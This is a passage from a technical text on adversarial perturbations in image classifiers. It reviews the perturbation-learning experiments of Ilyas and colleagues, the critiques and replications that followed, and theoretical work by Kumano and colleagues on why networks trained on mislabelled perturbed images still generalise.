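A network can largely learn the classes from perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every image in a training set towards a target class, labelled it with that class and trained a new network on the result. Few if any of the labels were correct, yet the new network classified 63.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly in one version of the experiment and 43.7% in a harder version. Guessing would give 10%. The success of this procedure, called perturbation learning, is the most direct evidence that perturbations carry features of the target class. Critics have questioned where the information comes from, since faint traces of visible features or peculiarities of the network used to make the perturbations might also explain the result.

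### From a frog to a "horse"

Ilyas and colleagues started with a source network, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. To turn a training photograph of a frog into an example of the target class "horse", they ran PGD on it for 100 steps with an L2 limit of 0.5. A perturbation at that limit, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values, changes each value by about 2.3 levels out of 255. The source network now classifies the picture as a horse, while a person still sees a frog. They then added the picture to the new training set with the label "horse".

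After every training image has been altered this way, a new network trains on the altered set by the usual method, without the original images or their labels. The test uses ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the network must classify a photograph of a frog as "frog".

The new network can learn from two kinds of clue in the altered picture. The picture still has the shape and colours of a frog, because a perturbation this small can barely change robust features. It also has a faint added pattern that the source network treats as evidence for "horse". Which clue predicts the label depends on how the researchers choose the targets.

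In the random version, each image gets a target drawn from all ten classes with equal probability. Frog photographs are therefore spread evenly over the ten labels, and about one in ten keep the label "frog". Since recognising a frog does not help predict the label, a network can only learn to predict it from the perturbation.

In the fixed version, every image gets the label of the next class in CIFAR-10's list. Frogs are labelled "horse", dogs are labelled "frog", and trucks, which come last, are labelled "aeroplane". The new network could fit its training set perfectly by recognising frogs and labelling them "horse", but it would then misclassify every clean frog. This version is the harder test because the visible features predict the training labels but lead to wrong answers on clean images.

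In the earlier example of snowfields and night scenes, brightness was the robust feature and a faint chequerboard was the non-robust one. Suppose each perturbation replaces the chequerboard with that of the target class and leaves the average brightness alone. In the fixed version, every picture labelled "night" is bright and has the night chequerboard, so both features predict the label. A clean night scene has the same chequerboard but is dark, so the new network will classify it correctly only if it gives the chequerboard more weight than the brightness. In the random version, bright pictures are as likely to have one label as the other, so the network gives brightness little weight and relies on the chequerboard.

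Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader ones, such as dog, bird and insect. They didn't use all of ImageNet because other parts of their study needed adversarial training, which is difficult and takes a lot of compute on the full dataset. The L2 limit for Restricted ImageNet was 3, or about 2 levels per colour value for a 224 by 224 pixel image. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

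| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes in Restricted ImageNet, so a network that labelled everything "dog" would score about 58% if each original class supplied equally many test images. But neither version would teach a network to do this, because random targets favour no class and the fixed rule gives the many dog photographs a different label.

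### Which clue did the new network use?

For the fixed version, Ilyas and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 network against both the correct labels and the shifted ones, under which a clean frog counts as a "horse". Its predictions matched the correct labels for 43.7% of images, the shifted labels for 16.2%, and neither for the remaining 40%. The network had therefore learned something from the visible features, but the perturbations had more influence on its predictions.

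They then repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained source network, keeping the same photographs, fixed labelling rule and limit on the perturbations. Small perturbations rarely change a robust network's prediction, so these should contain little that strongly predicts the target class. The new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. It had learned to recognise frogs and label them "horse", as one would expect if the perturbations contained no more useful features to learn from. This control shows that the 43.7% depends on the perturbations and cannot come from the pictures or the labelling rule.

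Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, in case their settings happened to suit the usual test images. The networks scored 55% after training with random targets and 44% after training with fixed ones.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) is mainly about data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training images to spoil the network that someone else trains on them, but it also describes a more striking variant. In one experiment, the researchers perturbed the images of each class towards a fixed target class, such as cats towards "frog" and frogs towards "truck". They labelled each image with its target class and removed every photograph of a cat before training. The new network could still classify unperturbed photographs of cats. The training images labelled "cat" all showed something else, perturbed towards "cat", so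 the perturbations must have supplied the information.

The same network failed on clean frogs. With the cat photographs gone, no training image had the label "frog", so the network could not learn that class. It tended to classify frogs as trucks, the label that frog photographs had in training. The network had evidently learned from both the perturbations and the visible content, and it relied on the visible content when the perturbations were missing.

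### Rebuilding images from a robust network's features

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Because nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the non-robust ones, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter the images, trying to keep only the features it relied on.

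Their method uses the network's penultimate layer, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$. The last layer computes the class scores as weighted sums of these numbers, so the list contains everything that the network uses to choose a class. To rebuild a photograph $x$ of a frog, the method starts from another training image $x_0$, chosen at random, such as a truck. It then adjusts the truck picture to solve

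$$\min_{x_r} \; \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2,$$

which means finding an image $x_r$ whose list of numbers is as close as possible to the frog's. For CIFAR-10, gradient descent took 1,000 steps of length 0.1. Nothing limited the total change except that colour values had to stay between 0 and 1. The finished image received the frog's correct label.

The features that the robust network uses should take their values from the frog, while any others should keep their values from the truck, the random starting image. Since the truck was chosen without regard to the label, those other features should not correlate with the label. This assumes that adjusting one set of features leaves the others unchanged, as Ilyas and colleagues stated openly.

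They built a control set the same way, but with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. Images rebuilt with the robust network looked like their labels, while those in the control set mostly still looked like their starting images, so a person would see, for example, a truck labelled "frog". The table compares networks trained on each set. Accuracy under attack is measured with L2 perturbations of two sizes.

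| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The new network trained on the rebuilt images by the ordinary method, without perturbed examples, and still withstood nearly half of the weaker attacks. The control rules out the rebuilding process as the cause. Longer attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, changed the result by at most two percentage points. Because the training used all the standard ingredients, such as the ResNet design, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, concluded that none of them makes a network vulnerable on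 every dataset.

The control set is a second demonstration of learning from images that look mislabelled. Its 87.68% accuracy is far above the scores for perturbation learning, probably because each image had to match a list of activations instead of one class, and could change by any amount. Accuracy also depended on the starting images. When Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise instead of photographs, clean accuracy fell to 45.60% for the control but only to 84.10% for the images rebuilt with the robust network.

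Even so, training on the rebuilt images gave much less robustness than adversarial training. Part of the gap came from poor generalisation. At ε = 0.25, the network resisted attack on 77.33% of its training images, 62.49% of test images rebuilt in the same way and 48.27% of ordinary test images.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment and found a wider gap against stronger attacks. A network trained on rebuilt CIFAR-10 images classified 84.5% of clean images correctly and 42.2% under an L∞ attack with a limit of 3/255. At 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. This test is harsher than the original because an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows an L2 length more than three times the largest limit in the table above.

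To find out why, the researchers used the newly trained network to rebuild the images once more. If the network had relied on robust features, the new images should have looked like their labelled classes. But most looked like their starting images, as they do when the source is an ordinary network. The researchers favour the explanation that a robust feature can itself be a combination of many non-robust ones. An image that displays the robust feature then also contains its non-robust components, which ordinary training can use.

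Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for later use, trained on robust features without class labels. They remained largely non-robust under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and Li and colleagues suggested that robust features alone may not be enough for reliable robustness. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues instead that the rebuilt images never isolated the robust features. On either view, the experiment with the rebuilt images shows that changing the data can change a network's robustness, but it does not provide a training set free of non-robust features.

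### Could visible features leak into the labels?

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the study, with replies. One comment concerned the random version of perturbation learning, where visible features in principle have no correlation with the new labels. But a perturbation towards "horse" might also make a picture's visible features very slightly more horse-like, and a network could learn from that shift.

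Engstrom and colleagues illustrated the problem with a single feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can shift it by 0.1. The feature is robust because no permitted perturbation comes close to changing its sign. With random targets, its correlation with the assigned label starts at zero. If the attacker moves it 0.1 towards the target each time, the average product of feature and label becomes 0.1, which is small but positive. A classifier that learned to follow this feature would classify every clean cat and dog correctly, because on clean images the feature is still +1 or −1.

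With fixed targets, the shift cannot help in this way. Every cat is labeled "dog" and has a feature value of 0.9, and every dog is labeled "cat" and has a value of −0.9. The average product is −0.9, so a classifier that learned to use this feature would misclassify every clean image. Engstrom and colleagues gave this as one of the main reasons for including the fixed version.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much the leak could matter. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten weighted sums of pixels, one for each class, as features. Because these features are linear, he could calculate exactly how much an attack could change them and confirm that they were robust to L2 perturbations of 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on the perturbed, relabelled images, using only these ten numbers for each image as input.

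The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean test images with random targets and 6.81% with fixed targets, where guessing would give 10%. Goh concluded that the random-target results should be interpreted with caution, but that the fixed-target results are more reliable and make it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy in that version.

Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the 88% appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The matching CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak could account for a larger share of the accuracy than his comparison suggests. Measured in percentage points above guessing, its share is 13.5 out of 53.3, or about a quarter. He also called his figure a weak lower bound, because a deep network could pick up robust features that no weighted sum of pixels captures.

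Ilyas and colleagues got a comparable figure when they used random targets with a robust source network: the new network scored 25.2% on clean images. Perturbations from a robust network should mainly shift robust features, so this score may largely reflect the same leak. The new network's test accuracy had declined during training, and 25.2% is the final value, so the leak may have helped it more at an earlier stage.

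The leak therefore weakens the evidence from the random version but doesn't fully explain its result, and it can't explain the result of the fixed version. The fixed version's lower score of 43.7% is the better evidence for non-robust features, because the network reached it despite visible features that pointed to the wrong answer. For the same reason, the score probably understates how much a network can learn from the perturbations.

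### Is it only learning from another network's mistakes?

Another objection concerns what the new network learns from the perturbed images. The source network was trained on correct labels, and it determined every perturbation. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the new network recovers part of what the source network learned, and that perturbations are just one way to transfer it. On this view, learning from perturbations is a form of distillation, which means training one network to imitate another. The second network normally learns from the first one's outputs, but here it learns from perturbed images with incorrect labels.

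To show that perturbations are unnecessary, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave it a test accuracy of 63.1%. He used it to label all 50,000 training images and discarded the ones it got right. This left 18,768 unaltered photographs, all mislabeled. A new ResNet-18, trained only on these photographs, classified 49.7% of the test images correctly, more than perturbation learning with fixed targets did.

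He also transferred knowledge from one network to another using pictures from a different task. A network trained on MNIST digits labelled the images in FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing with these labels classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when he adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing images to match the digits.

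Wallace's third experiment bears most closely on the feature account. He scattered 32 points at random over a square and gave each one of two labels at random. A small network learned all 32. He then perturbed each point by up to 0.12 in each direction so that the network misclassified it, gave it the wrong label, and trained a new network on the results. The new network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, while guessing would get about 16 right. Because the labels were random, the points had no features that could predict a new point's label. The new network had instead partly recovered the first network's decision boundary.

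Engstrom and colleagues replied that distillation can mean two things. In the narrow sense, the new network copies the source's weights. But their experiments also worked when the new network had a different design, and so had no matching weights to copy. In the broad sense, the new network comes to use the same features as the source. They accepted this description and said it was their own hypothesis, since copying useless quirks of the source network would not have helped on the test set.

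They interpreted Wallace's mislabelled photographs in the same way. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse in a meadow "frog". A network trained on such mistakes learns that green suggests a frog, which is often correct. A half-trained network tends to mislabel images that have something in common with the wrong class, possibly something visible. In perturbation learning, by contrast, the photograph has no such connection with the target class, so only the perturbation can link them.

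Another possibility is that any large collection of a network's predictions is enough to reconstruct it, whether or not the inputs contain features. This is true of a linear classifier, which can be determined from a limited number of labelled points. Engstrom and colleagues doubted that it holds for deep networks, which are far more flexible, and pointed to earlier work that failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. They also cited *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), in which Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool the source network but teach a new network nothing useful. If the source network's predictions were enough, the new network should have learned from these perturbations too.

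Both sides agree that information passes from the source network to the new one, and Wallace's experiments establish that this can happen without perturbations. They disagree about whether that information concerns the data or only the source network. Wallace's experiment with random points cannot settle this, because he tested the new network on the same 32 points that the first network had memorised. The CIFAR-10 experiments used test images on which neither network had trained, so behaviour copied from the source network could raise accuracy only if it was also useful for classifying new photographs.

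The source network learned from correct labels that people supplied, and the perturbations pass on part of what it learned from them. The objection therefore does correct one possible misreading, that the new network discovers what a horse looks like from unlabelled noise.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a more recent phenomenon, subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up behavioural traits from a teacher through training data whose content is unrelated to those traits. The effect does not appear when the two models derive from different reference models. Perturbation learning has no such restriction, which fits the reply that the perturbations carry features any suitable network can use, but the comparison is only partial because the two lines of work involve different tasks.

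### How far the result extends

Goh and Nakkiran, who were both sceptical at first, independently reproduced the main findings with their own code, as Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Goh reproduced the random and fixed versions with L2 perturbations, and Nakkiran reproduced the fixed version with both L2 and L∞ perturbations. Nakkiran found that the effect was easy to obtain and persisted across many settings.

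The 2026 repetition in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. It gave 62.0% with random targets, close to the original figure, and 33.4% with fixed targets, about ten points lower. The fixed version may be more sensitive to details of training, since its result depends on how much the network relies on each of two conflicting clues. Both scores are far above 10%.

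In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) extended the random version to five sets of medical images, including tissue slides, X-rays and ultrasound scans. They used a 16-layer convolutional network, images of 32 by 32 pixels and an L∞ limit of 4/255. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across classes so that common classes do not dominate. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, a network trained only on the perturbed and relabelled images reached 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% for ordinary training. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, a network trained the same way reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Doubling the limit changed individual scores but not the overall pattern.

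Mouton and colleagues inferred that a network with above-chance accuracy in this test must be using only non-robust features. Goh's measurements suggest that this inference is too strong, because random targets allow visible features to leak and the medical study did not include the version with fixed targets. The effect on PathMNIST is still probably too large for leakage to explain all of it, at least if the leak is about as large as the one Goh measured on CIFAR-10.

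Mouton and colleagues also tested these networks on images altered by blur, noise, compression and similar changes. Accuracy was only slightly above chance on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. Ordinary networks also lost much of their accuracy, falling from 88.55% to 24.89% on PathMNIST. Adversarially trained networks started lower, at 76.08%, and fell to 45.78%. Non-robust features can therefore predict the class within one set of images but become unreliable when conditions change.

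The value of non-robust features may also depend on the training method. Li and colleagues examined self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without class labels, for example by matching two altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches or removing added noise. They found that non-robust features extracted from adversarial examples, though useful for ordinary classification, were of little use in these settings, whereas robust features carried over well. They called the non-robust features shortcuts that belong to a particular way of training. Such features can still be useful in the sense defined earlier, but this result counts against the idea that they capture something about the object that would be useful to any learner.

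These repetitions varied the kind of image more than the kind of network. All the classifiers in the CIFAR-10 and medical repetitions were convolutional, and the images were small. Mouton and colleagues expect similar results for vision transformers, larger images and three-dimensional scans, but did not test these. They also did not test tasks other than classification, such as outlining an organ in a scan.

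## Why does a network trained on mislabelled perturbed images classify clean images correctly?

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) gives theorems that explain this result for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. In these networks, each perturbation is a faint copy of a weighted sum of the whole training set, in which images of the target class count positively and images of the other class count negatively. When a new network trains on many perturbed images, these copies add up, while the visible contents of the images should largely cancel if the labels are random. The argument is much weaker when every label contradicts its image, but that version of the experiment gives the best evidence for non-robust features.

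### A network with a flat decision boundary

The network takes an image $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns one number $f(x)$, whose sign is the predicted label, +1 or −1. Each of its $m$ hidden units computes an inner product $\langle w, x\rangle$, which means multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. It then applies the leaky ReLU,

$$\phi(s) = \max(s, \gamma s), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

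which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by γ. Half the units add their result to the output and half subtract it, always with a factor of $1/\sqrt{m}$. Training changes only the weights of the hidden units. It minimises the exponential or logistic loss by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and it continues without end.

The theory also needs the training images to be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is close to zero. If there are $N$ images, and the shortest and longest have lengths $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the condition is

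$$|\langle x_n, x_k\rangle| \le \frac{\gamma^3 R_{\min}^4}{3N R_{\max}^2} \quad \text{for all } n \ne k.$$

Frei, Vardi and colleagues had shown in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (2022) what happens to such a network. Up to a common scale, the units that add to the output all end up with the same weights $v$, and the units that subtract from it all end up with the same weights $u$. The prediction for an input $z$ is therefore +1 when $\phi(\langle v,z\rangle)$ is greater than $\phi(\langle u,z\rangle)$. Since φ always increases, this is the same as $\langle v,z\rangle$ being greater than $\langle u,z\rangle$, so the decision boundary is flat even though the network is not linear. The theorem also gives the direction of $v-u$. It is the direction of

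$$q = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n y_n x_n,$$

a sum of the training images in which each image is multiplied by its label $y_n$ and a positive weight $\lambda_n$. The network's prediction for $z$ is the sign of

$$\langle q, z\rangle = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle.$$

In effect, the network computes the similarity of $z$ to every training image, adds the similarities to images labelled +1 and subtracts those to images labelled −1. Each similarity has a weight between $1/(2R_{\max}^2)$ and $3/(2\gamma^2R_{\min}^2)$, so no single image can dominate. With images of equal length and γ = 0.9, the largest weight is at most 3.7 times the smallest. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) describes such classifiers as behaving like "a nearly uniform average of the training examples".

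Photographs in a collection are usually not nearly orthogonal to one another, although random data with many dimensions can be. The theorem's near-orthogonality condition is strict enough that no training image can be a weighted sum of the others, so there cannot be more images than input dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and only 3,072 input dimensions, so the theorem cannot apply to the full dataset.

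### The perturbation is a sum of training images

The score $\langle q,z\rangle$ has the same gradient, $q$, at every point. An attacker with an L2 limit of ε who wants to push image $x_n$ towards the target label $t_n$ should therefore add

$$\eta_n = \varepsilon\, t_n \frac{q}{\|q\|}.$$

The perturbation is a sum of labelled training images because $q$ is. In the theory, this is what it means for a perturbation to contain class features. If the images have equal weights in the sum and the classes are the same size, $q$ points from the average image of class −1 to the average image of class +1. The weights of Tanay and Griffin's linear digit classifiers had roughly this form.

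Kumano and colleagues attack the formula for the boundary to keep the algebra short. In an appendix, they reach similar conclusions for attacks on the network's output and for L∞ attacks, which use only the signs of the entries of $q$.

The formula gives every image the same perturbation, apart from its sign. In this respect, the perturbation is more like the universal perturbations Zhang and colleagues studied than like ordinary perturbations for deep networks, which vary from image to image.

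### Training on the perturbed images

A new network of the same design now trains on the images $x_n + \eta_n$ with the labels $t_n$. If the perturbed images are still nearly orthogonal, the flat-boundary theorem applies again, with new weights $\mu_n$. The new network's prediction for $z$ is the sign of

$$\sum_n \mu_n t_n \Big\langle x_n + \varepsilon t_n \frac{q}{\|q\|},\, z\Big\rangle = \sum_n \mu_n t_n \langle x_n,z\rangle + \varepsilon \sum_n \mu_n t_n^2\, \frac{\langle q,z\rangle}{\|q\|}.$$

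The target label appears twice in the last sum, once because the attacker used it to choose the direction of the perturbation and once because training used it as the label. Since $t_n^2 = 1$ for either label, the perturbations all contribute with the same sign. Dividing by the total weight, which is positive, leaves

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum_n \mu_n t_n \langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n \mu_n}}_{\text{label term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\varepsilon\,\frac{\langle q,z\rangle}{\|q\|}}_{\text{perturbation term}}.$$

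The label term comes from the visible images and their assigned labels. The perturbation term has the same sign as the source network's score, $\langle q,z\rangle$. The new network therefore agrees with the source network when the two terms have the same sign, or when the perturbation term is larger in magnitude.

A larger ε strengthens the perturbation term, but it also makes the perturbed images less orthogonal, because they all contain the same pattern or its negative. This limits ε to the order of $\sqrt{d/N}$, which shrinks as the training set grows. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that practical perturbations are usually larger, of order $\sqrt{d}$.

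With random labels, the label term is a sum of similarities with random signs, so it should stay small. For a test input weakly correlated with all the training images, Kumano and colleagues estimate that the label term is at most of order $d/N$, while the perturbation term is of order $d/\sqrt{N}$. They prove that, with random labels, the two networks agree on a given test input with probability at least 99.99% as $N$ and $d$ grow.

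The theorem excludes inputs that strongly resemble a few training images and correlate little with the rest, such as a training image itself. That image's randomly assigned label can affect the prediction as much as all the perturbations together. Test images are rarely near-copies of training images, so this exception should matter little in practice.

The theorem also assumes that the similarities in $\langle q,z\rangle$ do not mostly cancel. This requires the test input to resemble the images of one class fairly consistently, so the theorem assumes much of the class structure that makes classification possible.

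### An example with numbers

Suppose there are 1,000,000 inputs and 10,000 training images, exactly orthogonal and each of length 1,000. Let γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, and take all the weights to be equal. The test input is

$$z = \frac{1}{100}\sum_n y_n x_n.$$

It also has length 1,000, and its inner product with each training image is 10,000 times that image's label. The source network classifies it as +1.

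The near-orthogonality condition allows inner products of up to 0.9³ × 1,000² / 30,000 = 24.3. Inner products between perturbed images are at most 21, so the two-term formula applies. Since $z$ points in the same direction as $q$, the perturbation term is ε times the length of $z$, or 1,000. The label term is 10,000 times the average of $t_n y_n$. With random labels, that average is typically about 0.01 in size, so the label term is about 100, a tenth of the perturbation term.

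However, training does not weight the images equally. In the limit, every perturbed image must reach the same score for its assigned label. The pattern shared by all the perturbations contains a little of each image with its correct sign, so it raises this score for images that were randomly given their correct label and lowers it for mislabelled images, which therefore need larger weights. Solving the equations for equal numbers of each label gives the mislabelled images about 10% more than the average weight and the others about 10% less.

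This small difference cancels almost all of the effect of the perturbations. The label term now averages about −997 instead of zero. Adding the perturbation term of 1,000 leaves a total of about +3, with a random scatter of about 100, so the trained network's prediction for $z$ would be nearly random. If γ were 1, the network would be linear and the cancellation would be complete.

The proof of the random-label theorem treats the weights as independent of the labels, but in this example they depend on the labels. The theorem's conclusion may still hold as the number of images goes to infinity, because the small surplus then grows relative to the scatter. With γ = 0.9, though, the surplus would match the scatter only with millions of images. The comparison of 1,000 with 100 illustrates the proposed mechanism but does not describe what this network would do after training.

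### When every label is flipped

If every image gets the opposite label, $t_n = -y_n$, all the images are in the same position, so equal weights are exact. The label term is then −10,000 and the perturbation term is still 1,000. Their sum is −9,000, so the new network misclassifies $z$.

The perturbations in the example are too short to make the source network misclassify any of the training images. Each image is 10 units from the source network's decision boundary, and a perturbation of length 1 moves it only a tenth of the way there. The new network therefore trains entirely on mislabelled images that the source network still classifies correctly. For orthogonal images of equal length, the limit on ε that guarantees near-orthogonality for any choice of labels is at most about a sixth of the distance to the boundary.

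A longer perturbation can give the opposite result. With ε = 20, each image moves to its mirror image on the other side of the boundary. The mirror images are again exactly orthogonal, so the two-term formula still applies. The perturbation term is 20,000 and the total is +10,000, so the new network classifies $z$ correctly. This special case depends on the example's perfect symmetry and lies outside the range that Kumano and colleagues' general condition allows.

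Appendix H tries to explain flipped labels by adding the assumption that each image is the sum of a robust part and a non-robust part, and that the parts of different images are nearly orthogonal. It also assumes that the ordinary source network uses only the non-robust parts, so $q$ becomes a sum of those parts alone. For a test input made of non-robust parts, it states that the score from the perturbations grows with $\sqrt{N}$, while the score from the flipped images stays roughly constant. The score from the perturbations would therefore be larger for large $N$.

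The appendix does not derive the claim that the flipped images' score stays constant. The images still contain their non-robust parts, now with the wrong labels, and those parts also appear in the test input. Under the stated assumptions, their contribution seems to grow with $\sqrt{N}$ as well. The result would then depend on the exact sizes of the two terms, which the appendix does not compare. Even if the claim is correct, assuming that the source network uses only non-robust parts presupposes much of what the feature account is supposed to explain.

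The theory is weakest for flipped labels, which are the two-class version of the fixed targets in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. Those fixed targets provide the strongest experimental evidence because they rule out leakage from visible features.

### A few pixels, or a background of pure noise

The same algebra applies when the attacker may change only some of the inputs, but by any amount. The best attack changes the inputs where $q$ has its largest entries, so the perturbation is a weighted sum of the training images restricted to those positions. Kumano and colleagues conclude that even such a sparse pattern carries class features. Their argument that learning succeeds requires the share of inputs changed to stay fixed as the images get larger, so it does not cover attacks on a handful of pixels in an arbitrarily large image.

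They also considered perturbations added to pure noise. Each background consists of independent random values between −1 and 1 and has a random target label, so it contains no visible object that could leak information into the labels. With $M$ noise pictures, they estimate that the label term is at most of order $\sqrt{d}/M$ and that the perturbation term is at least of order $d/\sqrt{MN}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If $d$ is greater than $M^2$, $M$ is at least $N$, and both $d$ and $M$ are large, the new network agrees with the source network on a given input with probability at least 99.99%. It can classify all of the original training images correctly without having seen any of them.

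Noise also largely avoids the cancellation in the numerical example. There, $q$ was a sum of the images the new network trained on, so small changes in the images' weights could offset the perturbations. Random noise pictures have almost no component along $q$ when inputs far outnumber pictures.

To test the noise result, Kumano and colleagues trained a source network on 1,000 noise pictures with random labels, which stood in for natural images. They then perturbed 10,000 other noise pictures and trained a new network on them. When each picture had 10,000 inputs, the new network gave 99% of the original 1,000 pictures the labels that the source network had learned. When the training pictures were not perturbed, it matched 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy fell to 65% with only 100 perturbed pictures, and to 80% when the source network had 10,000 pictures to learn instead of 1,000.

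The theorem requires fewer than 100 perturbed images for this number of inputs, so the 99% result is far outside the range it covers. The labels were also random, as in Wallace's test with random points. The result therefore shows that perturbations can transmit a decision boundary, but not that they contain features that help classify new images.

The experiments on real images used deeper networks, to which the theorems do not apply. The network was a six-layer convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a WideResNet (a ResNet with more filters in each layer) for CIFAR-10. Random targets here came from only the nine wrong classes, so no image kept its correct label. Fixed targets followed the same next-class rule as in the original experiment. Attacks on a few pixels could change up to 10 pixels in MNIST, 35 in FashionMNIST and 150 in CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on clean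 images, where guessing would give about 10%.

| Perturbation | Background and targets | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 limit | Images, random | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| L2 limit | Images, fixed | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| L∞ limit | Images, random | 89.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| L∞ limit | Images, fixed | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |
| Few pixels | Images, random | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
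| Few pixels | Images, fixed | 0.71% | 1.31% | 16.8% |
| L2 limit | Noise, random | 27.9% | 30.2% | 10.2% |
| L∞ limit | Noise, random | 31.9% | 26.2% | 9.74% |
| Few pixels | Noise, random | 33.2% | 26.2% | 9.87% |

Scores are higher with random targets than with fixed targets in every comparison, as expected from the two-term formula. In the few-pixel experiments with fixed targets, accuracy on MNIST and FashionMNIST was far below 10%, probably because the new networks learned to match the visible digits and clothes with their shifted labels, so the label term dominated. But the fixed-target scores of 42.8% and 51.5% on CIFAR-10 show that perturbations can outweigh visible features in deep networks. The theory does not explain this without the extra assumption.

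Networks trained on perturbed noise learned something about digits and clothing but nothing measurable about CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may differ too much from photographs for a network to extract features that also work on photographs. Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that perturbations for photographs may also depend more on the image beneath them. The noise experiments do not distinguish between these two explanations.

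### Wide networks and any data

In a second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki replaced the near-orthogonality requirement and the limit on ε with a requirement that the hidden layer be very wide. They describe orthogonality as hard to satisfy in real datasets and the earlier limit on ε as unrealistically tight.

| | Nearly orthogonal images | Wide networks |
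|---|---|---|
| Training images | Nearly orthogonal | Any |
| Attack | On the formula for the boundary | One step along the network's gradient |
| Limit on ε | Order $\sqrt{d/N}$ | None |
| Training time | Infinite | Any |
| Loss | Exponential or logistic | Differentiable and non-decreasing |
| Activation | Leaky ReLU, no biases | ReLU or leaky ReLU, with biases |
| Hidden units | Any number | Very many, but finite |

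Both theories cover networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow to separate two classes. The papers count layers differently, so a "two-layer" network here means one with a hidden layer and an output layer. In the wide-network theory, the hidden layer's weights and biases (constants added to each unit's weighted sum) start at random values. The output weights are also random but stay fixed during training.

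The proof relies on lazy training. When a hidden layer is wide enough, each unit's weights need to move only slightly for the network's output to change a great deal. Training therefore almost never changes whether a ReLU unit is active for a given image. With the set of active units nearly fixed, the equations of training become simple enough to solve.

The simplest version uses the loss $\ell(s) = s$. Its slope is constant, so every image has the same weight in the gradient throughout training, however well the network already classifies it. If the source network trains for a time $T_f$, its output is approximately

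$$f(z) \approx \frac{T_f}{N}\sum_{n} y_n\, \Phi(x_n,z)\,\langle x_n,z\rangle.$$

For a ReLU network, $\Phi(x_n,z)$ is the probability that a randomly initialised unit is active for both $x_n$ and $z$, so it is larger for similar inputs. The comparison still covers every training image, but similar images now count for more. The number of hidden units must be at least of order $d^2(T_f+T_g)^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $T_g$ is the new network's training time. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs, so $d^2$ alone is about 9.4 million.

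The perturbation for image $x_n$ then points along

$$t_n\left(\frac{T_f}{N}\sum_{k} y_k\, \Phi(x_n,x_k)\, x_k + \xi_n\right),$$

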